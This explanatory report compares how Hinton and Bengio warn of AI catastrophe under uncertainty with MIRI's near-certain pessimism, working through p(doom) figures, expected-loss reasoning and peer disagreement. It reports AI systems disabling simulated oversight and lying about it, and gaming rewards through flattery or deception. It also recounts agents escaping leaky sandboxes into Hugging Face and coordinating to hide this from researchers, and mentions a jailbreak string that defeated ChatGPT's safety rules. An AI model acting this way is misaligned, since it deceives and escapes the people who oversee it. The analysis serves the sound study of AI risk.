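# How Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of AI catastrophe under uncertainty, compared with near-certain pessimism

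## Two ways to warn of the same danger

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research on neural networks laid the foundation for today's artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, both have warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. They present this as a serious possibility whose probability is unknown or ranges widely, an approach this report calls "hedged framing". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, warns of much the same danger with far more confidence. Its researchers hold that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods, a view this report calls "high-confidence pessimism".

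### The people

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of each connection. When Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, the idea that such networks could produce intelligence was in disrepute, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. He pursued the idea anyway, and is now known largely for back-propagation, a procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce that error. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), credited him with a method that can find properties in data on its own.

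Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, worked on the problem that words can be combined in far too many ways for a computer to learn each combination. His solution, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), was word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words mathematically so that a network can recognise the same idea in different phrasings. He is now the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* credits them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Journalists have since called the three the godfathers of AI.

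Hinton and Bengio changed their minds within months of each other. In early May 2023 Hinton, then 75, announced that he was leaving Google, partly because of his age and partly because he had come to see digital intelligence differently. He had long thought computer models weaker than the brain. Now, as Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports, he spoke of a fairly imminent "existential threat". (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.)

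When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had expected human-level AI in decades to centuries, and by 2023 expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He also concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

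LeCun did not follow them. Fortune (2023) was already presenting him that June as the godfather who disagreed. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and expects present methods to fall short of human-level AI for quite a while. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that by October 2026 he was the only one of the three laureates without deep concern about the risks. Since the field's leading experts disagree, their expertise alone does not settle the matter.

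MIRI took up the subject two decades before the laureates did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher without a university post, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. For most of its history, it did mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe. Its president, Nate Soares, is a former software engineer. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title fairly summarizes the institute's position.

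### How people could lose control

Hinton, Bengio and MIRI all begin with AI's capability, and they see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Hinton argued in 2023 that digital systems have an advantage no brain can match, because many copies of one model can run on different machines and share whatever any of them learns, while a person who has learned quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly. Bengio adds that spoken language carries about 39 bits per second, many orders of magnitude less than computers can exchange. MIRI's *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025, points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that AI took a year to go from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

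A modern AI system acquires its goals through training, rather than from developers writing them in line by line. Bengio's September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, explains how this leaves room for error. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to imitate an enormous body of writing by people who were pursuing their own goals. In the second, reinforcement learning, trial and error makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The score only approximates what the developers want. If human raters reward answers that please them, the system can also earn the reward by flattering or deceiving them.

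Researchers call the result misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that Bengio chairs, describes a small experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour, so the researchers could not have determined from the agent's score which of the two it had learned. As Bengio points out, words such as "pursue" and "seek" are shorthand for how a trained system behaves and imply nothing about consciousness.

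The last part of the argument is about subgoals. Whatever a system's final goal is, the system is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and has more influence over its surroundings. Bengio calls subgoals like these instrumental goals. MIRI argues that a capable system with a goal needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because shutdown would prevent it from meeting that goal, as would attempts to give it a different one.

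In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma 2026), Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. Greater intelligence therefore prevents the crude misreading, which is a point in the optimists' favour. But Hinton thinks a system that understands perfectly well what people meant may still take control away from them, because having control is the way to get things done.

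"Loss of control" means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for this: the systems can undermine human control, they tend to use that ability harmfully, and they are deployed with the access and opportunity to do so. When the report came out in February 2026, most of the evidence came from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but agents still failed on long tasks and lost track of their progress.

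That assessment predates July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called the recent incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. LeCun drew the opposite lesson, telling Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have held them, were leaky and badly designed. He is probably right about how they got out. But his explanation accounts less well for something Hinton stresses, that the agents also worked together to hide what they were doing from the researchers, which nobody had asked them to do. The break-in is evidence of misaligned behaviour and troublesome subgoals in real systems, but because people regained control, it is not evidence that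 such systems can already keep people from stopping them.

### Probability, confidence and demand

Someone can accept every step of that story and still think disaster unlikely. People who argue about AI risk often fail to distinguish between how likely a speaker thinks disaster is, how sure the speaker is of that estimate, and how strong a measure the speaker asks for. Separating these questions clarifies much of the disagreement between those who hedge their warnings and those who are highly confident of disaster.

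P(doom) is the nickname for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These figures are harder to compare than they look because the event, time span and conditions vary with the speaker. If the yearly risk stays constant, 10% within ten years is the same estimate as 19% within twenty. MIRI's research leadership gives "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. Hinton's figures have ranged from 10% to more than half, and he doesn't always give a time span.

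Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from decades of records. But as Bengio observed in 2023, there are no records for machines more intellectually capable than people, and so no statistics on what is safe. This is deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on, or justify, a single probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others find it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe the harm could be.

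People confuse high probability with high confidence partly because a very high probability leaves little room for doubt about the estimate itself. Someone whose estimates average 15% may find both 2% and 35% plausible. Someone whose estimates average 90% can give at most a one-in-five chance that the right figure is 50% or lower, because a greater chance would pull the average below 90%. By giving such a high number, MIRI therefore claims to know more about the outcome than someone who gives a middling one. It does not claim the same confidence about the date, and would be only "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. LeCun, with his "zero concerns," makes the same kind of claim about the outcome from the other end of the scale. Bengio objected to both extremes in 2023, when he wrote that neither certainty of doom nor ridicule of the risk as science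 fiction fits an open-minded weighing of the evidence.

An imaginary voter, Anna, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%. She admits that 2%, 8% and 35% all seem equally defensible and that 15% is just their average. She still demands a ban on superintelligence. Many people would find this odd because they think anyone so unsure should ask for something milder.

Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, shows why this need not be odd. If the harm is the death of 8 billion people, Anna's 15% gives an expected loss of 1.2 billion lives. Her doubts about the 15% do not reduce the expected loss. It is 160 million lives at 2%, 640 million at 8% and 2.8 billion at 35%, and the average of those three is again 1.2 billion.

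Whether a ban makes sense then depends on what it would achieve and what it would cost. Write $p$ for the probability of disaster without the ban, $q$ for the probability with it, $L$ for the size of the loss and $C$ for the cost of the ban in the same units. The ban is worth having when

$$(p - q)\,L > C.$$

If Anna believes a ban would cut the risk from 15% to 10%, it saves 400 million lives in expectation. She has to weigh that against the costs, such as medical treatments that would arrive later. Her neighbour may also put the risk at 15% but oppose the ban because he expects other countries to ignore it, so that $q$ is hardly lower than $p$. A third person may put the risk at 95% and, for the same reason, have no policy to propose.

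Hinton's record shows that the policies he supports depend only loosely on how probable he thinks catastrophe is. In May 2023 he thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect anyone to do so, and he had no solution. In October 2025 he and Bengio signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text. By September 2026 he was comparing good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. The last two positions are compatible, since one concerns superintelligence and the other AI in general, but nobody could have deduced either from his p(doom).

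Expected loss has its own weaknesses. If the loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-million chance seems to justify almost any measure, so the argument depends on how well the probability is supported. Under deep uncertainty, that support is missing. Anna gave her three figures equal weight, but a sceptic could choose 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% with equal justification. Here Hinton's and Bengio's side of the debate relies on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against grave harm.

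Low confidence also makes it attractive to wait for better evidence, which is sensible if the evidence arrives before the harm does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because early action may be ineffective or even harmful, while late action may leave society exposed.

By the autumn of 2026, the two camps' demands had become similar. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI asks for a full ban and, as a step with wider appeal, an "off-switch", which is the ability to track advanced hardware, confine the most advanced work to monitored sites and halt that work if governments decide to. Bengio wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators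 in the United States and Britain had bills before them to ban superintelligent AI.

The camps still differ in how much certainty they claim, and that difference may have had its own effects. A warning that admits doubt might win over people whom a prediction of near-certain death would repel, but it might also give government ministers a reason to wait. These effects are hard to isolate because the messengers differ too. A Nobel laureate who says "perhaps" may persuade people because of the prize rather than the hedging. With that caution, we can ask whom the hedged warnings persuaded and whether they made the danger seem less urgent.

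## Hinton's numbers from 2023 to 2026

Journalists who want a number for the danger of AI tend to ask Hinton. He usually gives one and adds that it isn't based on a calculation. Since 2024 the number has nearly always been 10 to 20%, but the event it describes has changed from one interview to the next, and the time span has shrunk from thirty years to about ten. Hinton has also said that the figure is not quite his own.

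### From no number to 10 to 20%

In March 2023, while Hinton still worked at Google, a CBS interviewer asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. In the transcript, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he laughs, puts the chance between "naught percent and 100 percent", and adds that it is "not inconceivable". He was worried about a political system in which everybody would have to be sensible.

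Hinton left Google in May 2023. Nolan writes in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that Hinton wanted to speak openly about the dangers without ties to a large company restricting him. He first put the chance of extinction at one in ten. When an interviewer on the BBC's *Today* programme asked in December 2024 whether he had revised that estimate, he said "not really" and gave 10 to 20%. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) reported that the chance of extinction within three decades had increased. His new range does suggest an increase, although he said he had not really changed his estimate.

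Hinton explained on video that same year where the range came from. His own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but he didn't give that figure, since other people thought the risk was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he found 10 to 20% plausible. Few of the later interviews repeat this explanation, and anyone who has missed it will misread the number.

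By April 2025 Hinton was estimating the probability of a different event, AI taking control. He told CBS it was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and said pretty much all the experts could agree on that. He then narrowed it to 10 to 20%, which he said unfortunately put him in agreement with Elon Musk, and called this estimate a "wild guess". That July, he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years, according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), and described all such figures as gut feelings.

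Hinton was back at 10 to 20% on CNN in August 2026. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A month later, the podcaster Ezra Klein brought up the estimate with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives an account of their exchange, in which the estimate had become a 10 to 20% chance of societal collapse.

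These events differ. An AI could take control and leave people alive, and a society could collapse with no AI in charge. Suppose half of all takeovers would end in extinction and AI could cause extinction in no other way. A 10 to 20% chance of takeover would then mean a 5 to 10% chance of extinction. Hinton has given the same range for takeover and extinction, which makes sense only if he thinks a takeover would nearly always kill everyone, or if the range is too rough to reflect the difference. The second explanation better fits his own description of the range.

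### Whose 10% it was in September 2026

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made headlines in September 2026 for posting on X that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He posted this after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about superintelligence. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) carries the BBC's account. According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), Hubinger also thought the current risk was low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

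On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about it. He answered that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that nobody really knew how to make a sensible one, and that saying only 1% would be silly. The fullest report of the exchange is 凤凰网's Chinese-language *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which draws on Business Insider. Benčić's Croatian report, *Čuveni nobelovac* (2026), gives the same figure and ten-year period.

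News reports soon misattributed the claim. 凤凰网 attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon, and The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) named Hinton in the headline, though an Anthropic researcher had made the claim. The difference matters because calling another person's estimate "not unreasonable" is a much weaker commitment than making the estimate oneself. Hinton could also have called 5% or 30% "not unreasonable" without contradicting himself.

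Then, on 21 October, the headline on Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted Hinton as saying that he was no doomer and saw a 1% chance of AI destroying us. The Spanish version, El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA* (2026), has the same number, so it was not a translation error. Hinton had called that figure silly six weeks earlier. He may have had a narrower event in mind, or an editor may have dropped a qualifier, since he had given CBS "more than 1%" as a lower bound the year before. It is unlikely that his estimate had fallen tenfold. Eight days before the headline, the Guardian published an interview, summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, in which he replied to Huang and based his argument on a 10% risk. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there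 was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, but he gave her no number.

| Date | Outlet | Event | Time span | Figure | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS, in *Geoffrey Hinton* | AI wipes out humanity | none | between 0 and 100% | "not inconceivable" |
| 2024 | Video | existential threat | none reported | above 50% privately, 10–20% publicly | allows for other people's opinions |
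| December 2024 | BBC *Today*, in Protothema | extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | none beyond the range |
| April 2025 | CBS, in Nolan | takeover | none reported | 10–20%, or at least between 1 and 99% | "wild guess" |
| July 2025 | Thompson interview, in dig.watch | catastrophic harm | 20 years | 20% | gut feeling |
| August 2026 | CNN, in Scribner | "doom"; later retold as societal collapse | none reported | 10–20% | "wild guess", "gut feeling" |
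| 9 September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight*, in 凤凰网 | extinction | 10 years | 10% (Hubinger's figure was "more than 10%") | not unreasonable, but nobody knows how to estimate it |
| 13 October 2026 | Guardian, in Constantin | AI wipes out humanity | coming decades | 10–20%, as his standing figure | no specific prediction intended |
| 21 October 2026 | El País, in Alpañés | AI destroys us | none in the headline | 1% | "not a doomer" |
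| November 2026 | Channel 4 News, in Kennedy | extermination | none reported | no number | "a significant chance" |

### A shorter time span

On *Newsnight*, Hinton said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer. He added that others thought it would come much sooner.

The first of those spans also appears in Hinton's forecast for artificial general intelligence, AI with a human range of abilities. *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (CNN Business, August 2025) quoted him as having once expected it in 30 to 50 years, but now thinking "between five and 20 years" a reasonable bet. His window for catastrophe therefore appears to follow his forecast of when machines will match or overtake people. That forecast is a judgement about the speed of research, on which there is at least some evidence.

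The effect of the shorter span on the probability depends on what the 10 to 20% measures. One possibility is the chance of disaster within a stated period. In that case, a 10% risk spread evenly over thirty years comes to about 0.35% a year, while the same 10% spread over ten years comes to about 1.05% a year, three times as high. If that higher rate continued for the full thirty years, the total risk would be 27%.

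Hinton's figure could also be conditional, meaning the chance of disaster once superintelligence exists. An earlier arrival would then leave the probability unchanged, which would explain why the number has been so stable. His sentence on CBS does not quite fit this reading, because he spoke of the possibility that AI gets much smarter than us *and then* takes over. The chance of both happening should rise as the first becomes more likely. Suppose he thinks a superintelligence would have a one in five chance of taking over. If he gives it a 50% chance of arriving within the period, the combined risk is 10%. If he raises that chance to 90%, the combined risk is 18%. Both results fall inside his range, so he could keep giving the same range even if his estimate of the risk had nearly doubled.

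Hinton's deadlines for governments come earlier than the disasters he forecasts. Ma reports that in September 2026, after a briefing for senators, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In October he gave people "a couple of years" to adapt to what he called alien beings. These timelines are consistent because laws take time to work and may have to be in place before the systems they govern. The shorter deadline is probably the most informative part of the warning for someone deciding what to do this year, and it does not depend on his percentage estimate of the risk.

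### What deference does to a number

In 2024, Hinton described a step that forecasters often take. They form their own estimate, then adjust it toward the views of other informed people. Some forecasters call the first estimate an independent impression and the adjusted one an all-things-considered view.

Say that Hinton's own estimate is 50% and that four colleagues put the risk at 1, 5, 10 and 20%. The simplest way to pool the five is to average them:

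$$\frac{50 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 20}{5} = 17.2\%.$$

Another common method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 20% is odds of 1/4. The geometric mean of the odds multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root:

$$\left(1 \times \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{1}{19} \times \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.108.$$

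Odds of 0.108 correspond to a probability of $0.108/1.108$, or about 9.8%. The same five opinions therefore give 17.2% or 9.8%, depending on the method. Hinton has never said he uses either method, and "sort of 10 to 20%" does not sound like a calculated result.

The methods give different results because they treat extreme opinions differently. If the most sceptical colleague moves from 1% to 0.01%, the simple average barely changes, from 17.2% to 17.0%, but the geometric mean drops from 9.8% to 4.1%. The colleague's estimate has fallen by less than one percentage point, but on the odds scale it has fallen about a hundredfold.

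One reasonable argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. If all five people learned something that doubled their odds of disaster, the geometric mean would be 17.8% either way, while the simple average would be 29.4% if they pooled first and 25.9% if they updated first. But the geometric mean also gives anyone who claims near-certainty a lot of influence over the group's estimate. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the risk at 99.99%, according to Scribner. Adding him to the five raises the simple average to 31% and the geometric mean to 42%.

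So the choice of colleagues matters at least as much as the method. Hinton's pool was "everybody I know". People who know Hinton are not a random sample of informed opinion, and many of them have learned from each other or from him. Scribner reproduces a less personal survey, in which MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. These are also opinions, but an outsider can at least find out who holds them.

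### When a dissenter should give way

Philosophers have argued for two decades about how people should respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally able and with the same evidence, disagrees with them. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither has a special reason to think the other slipped this time. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a general rule of this kind, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007).

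Thomas Kelly argues against splitting the difference in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). One of the friends may have added correctly, and that friend would be giving up a belief the bill supports only because someone else made a mistake. The reply is that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure. During the disagreement, each can think "I reasoned correctly", so that thought can't settle who should yield.

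Yielding seems right in the restaurant case mainly because the friends have been equally good at sums in the past. Nobody has a record of forecasting machine takeovers, so Hinton can judge whether LeCun, for instance, is his peer on this question only by looking at LeCun's opinions on related ones, such as whether present methods will soon reach human-level AI. They disagree about those too. In Elga's example of the abortion debate, opponents disagree about so many connected matters that neither has grounds, before the argument begins, for counting the other as equally reliable, so his equal weight rule gives them little guidance. Christensen would warn that if Hinton rates LeCun as less reliable *because* LeCun thinks the risk is small, he is using his conclusion to dismiss the evidence against it.

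Some deference to colleagues looks reasonable when Hinton lowers his estimate from above 50% to 10 to 20%. His main reasons for worry, such as the ability of digital systems to share what they learn, have been public since 2023. His colleagues have heard them and many remain less worried, which is some evidence that the reasons are weaker than they seem to him. He also says that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, and someone who believes that should not hold firmly to 50%.

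But it isn't clear that Hinton deferred to his peers in the philosophers' sense, which would mean he no longer believed his old figure. He said, in the present tense, that he actually thinks the risk is above 50% but doesn't report that figure. Taken literally, he kept his belief and changed only what he reports. That is closer to courtesy, or to summarizing a divided field, and it needs a different justification. A good one is that millions of people will hear a Nobel laureate announce 50% and never hear the colleague at 5%, so a figure that reflects more of the field's views may inform them better than his private view would.

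The pooled figure misleads listeners who take it for Hinton's own. In the invented example, they hear 17.2% and cannot tell that one person puts the chance at 50% and another at about 1%. Four people at 1% and one at 82% would give the same average, as would five people who all say 17.2%. These groups should worry a listener in different ways. The unanimous group at least agrees on the level of risk, but in the divided groups somebody must be badly wrong, and it would be worth finding out who.

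A listener who tries to pool the estimates herself fares even worse. If she hears the four colleagues' private estimates and Hinton's pooled one, assumes that all five are independent, and averages them, she gets 10.6% instead of the correct 17.2%, because she has counted the colleagues once in their own figures and again in his. With the geometric mean, she gets 6.5% instead of 9.8%. She also can't give Hinton's own view extra weight if she thinks he knows the subject best. Counting his view for half and the other four together for half would give 29.5%, but she needs his private estimate of 50% to work that out.

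The same confusion affects comparisons with MIRI. Its leaders give "upward of 90%" without adjusting for the views of people who disagree with them, whereas Hinton's 10 to 20% includes such an adjustment. Without it, Hinton's estimate is more than 50%, which is the figure to compare with MIRI's. A real gap remains, and MIRI's estimate assumes that governments fail to act, a condition Hinton does not attach. Still, a good part of the difference between the usual figures comes from the choice of whether to adjust for other people's views, rather than from disagreement about AI.

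Hinton could avoid most of this by giving both numbers each time, as he did in 2024. But a broadcaster would probably report only one, and "Nobel laureate says more likely than not" makes the better headline, so he understandably prefers to give only the lower number.

### Whether such numbers are science

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using these figures. They say forecasters cannot base a probability of extinction on similar past cases, because there are none, or on an accepted theory of AI, because none exists comparable to the one astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that putting a number on a judgement makes it more reliable.

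People have a record of making good judgemental forecasts of elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting common events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones. A small calculation supports them. Suppose one forecaster gives a certain kind of disaster a 10% chance of happening in any decade, and another gives it 1%. After one decade without the disaster, the evidence favours the second forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. After thirty such decades it favours her by about 17 to 1, but nobody can wait 300 years. If the disaster is extinction, there will also be no one left to check the forecasts once it happens.

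They also point to a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and forecasters with excellent records debated the question for months. The median expert ended at a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median forecaster at 0.38%. If the estimates meant what probabilities usually mean, so much discussion should have brought them closer together.

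Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the numbers to justify restrictive laws, though they do not conclude that the risk is zero. In their view, a government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and somebody else's hunch is not such a reason. They prefer policies that are worthwhile whether the true risk is high or low.

Huang put the objection more bluntly in his September 2026 conversation with Klein. He said the 10% was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He called the predictions hurtful and argued that they could scare away from college young people who might expect AI to take the jobs they would be studying for. In his view, all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and the track record of AI doomers generally was "literally horrible".

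Huang sells the chips the industry runs on, so his argument needs checking, but that isn't a reason to reject it. He is right about the status of the number, which Hinton himself had called a wild guess on CNN the month before. His criticism of Hinton's record is weaker. Hinton has made bad forecasts. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still employ a great many radiologists. But as the calculation above suggests, a few years without disaster are almost no evidence for or against his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of one over some decades.

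Hinton's errors have also gone in both directions. He once thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years off. He told the Guardian that only a few years ago nobody took seriously the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves, and that since then "it's all happened". That is a fair point about his critics' record, but it supports the claim that agents can misbehave together more strongly than it supports any particular probability that they will kill everyone.

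Hinton's main answer to Huang was that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that if you were told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on it.

The example is persuasive because it shifts the argument from estimating the risk to deciding whether to accept it. Most people would refuse the bus at a risk of 20%, 10% or 1%, and probably even at one in a thousand. If every plausible figure leads to the same decision, nobody needs to know which one is right, and calling the 10% unscientific doesn't undermine the argument. Huang seems to accept something like this when he isn't talking about percentages. According to Constantin, he said in the same conversation that AI labs that lack control should not ship their products.

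Still, the decision about the bus is easier than the one about AI. A passenger who stays behind loses a few minutes and can take the next bus. Holding back AI would mean giving up medical treatments that Hinton himself expects, and nobody can opt out of the risk alone, because the people who want to go ahead would expose everyone else to it. The passenger has also been told that the risk is 10%, presumably by someone who has inspected the brakes, while Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has been able to make a comparable inspection for AI.

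Hinton's warning doesn't depend on the 10% figure, but it does need a lower bound. If the true risk could just as well be one in a million, a cautious person might accept it. He seems to know this, since he has been much firmer about the lower bound than about any figure above it. He told CBS that nearly all experts accept more than 1%, and told *Newsnight* that 1% would be silly. His claim about the experts is overstated. LeCun rates the danger well below that of a nuclear holocaust, and the tournament's best forecasters put it under 0.5%. Hinton also defends the lower bound by saying that people have never had to manage anything smarter than themselves. This explains why nobody can rule out a high figure, but it does not by itself explain why a very low one would be silly. Anyone who wants to act on the warning without trusting the number still needs a reason to reject a very low estimate.

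## Bengio's argument from ignorance to precaution

Bengio rejects a very low estimate because, he argues, nobody knows how to control a machine smarter than people, and there are plausible ways for such a machine to become dangerous. He concludes that governments are obliged to act before anyone has settled how likely disaster is, though he doesn't claim that these reasons make it likely.

Bengio built his case in four texts. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, is a dialogue with an imaginary sceptic, which he wrote partly in the hope that someone would convince him not to worry. In an essay that August, he asked why AI researchers disagree so strongly about the danger. That December, he told US senators what the law should do about the danger in his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from July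 2024, he answered the objections he had met in a year of debates.

### The argument in seven premises

Bengio never numbers his premises, but the four texts support this reconstruction:

1. AI that matches or outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks is possible, and it may arrive within years.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend.
3. There are plausible ways for it to end up with goals that conflict with human survival.
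4. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody can justify a single probability.
5. The loss could be as large as human extinction, and nobody could undo it.
6. Laws, treaties and safety research take years, possibly longer than the technology will.
7. When an action might lead to a catastrophe of unknown probability, decision-makers should take precautions instead of waiting for certainty.

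Governments should therefore act now, and developers should have to show that their most powerful systems are safe.

Bengio relies most on premise 2. In 2024 he called it "a very simple and indisputable fact" and complained that people who told him not to worry could not offer a method for controlling even the AI systems that existed then.

Premise 3 keeps the argument from being a pure appeal to ignorance. Nobody can state the probability that deep-sea drilling will wake a monster, but nobody takes precautions against it because no known process leads from drilling to monsters. Bengio gave the senators three processes by which AI could lead to catastrophe. A person could tell a powerful system to preserve itself above all else, and some researchers have said publicly that they would welcome AI replacing humanity. Developers could try to build in safety rules and fail, as when researchers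 found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question. Or a system trained on rewards could come to treat the reward as the goal and take control of whatever dispenses it.

Bengio admitted to senators in 2023 that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. That was a large concession then, but it has become smaller. By early 2026, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, and that models now showed early signs of deception and cheating.

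In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) distinguishes knowing nothing about a situation from knowing a good deal about it but being unable to state the odds. For example, a father with a job offer in another city may know that his teenage daughter needs close friends and makes them easily, yet have no idea whether she will find a suitable friend there. Gardiner thinks climate science is like this, because the basic physics of greenhouse gases is beyond dispute but the size of the warming is not.

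AI is a harder case because researchers have no equivalent of the physics, no accepted theory for estimating how much danger a given increase in capability brings. They are not completely ignorant, though, since they have watched training produce goals that nobody intended. Bengio makes a similar distinction in the FAQ, between "unlikely" and "uncertain". If a scenario is broadly plausible and only the details are unclear, he thinks people should work on the details instead of dismissing the scenario. This is fair, but it assumes that the scenario is broadly plausible, which sceptics such as LeCun deny.

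### His dates and figures

In the FAQ, Bengio gives his revised forecast of 5 to 20 years as a 95% confidence interval. Counting from 2023, the range runs from 2028 to 2043. Two months later he lowered the confidence to 90%, which doubles the chance that the true date lies outside the range. He didn't explain the change, and he probably didn't mean readers to rely heavily on either percentage.

In his July testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio said that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their dates. By December he described all three as expecting AI to match people at most or all knowledge work in anywhere from a few years to a few decades. So their disagreement about the danger can't come entirely from disagreement about whether such AI is possible.

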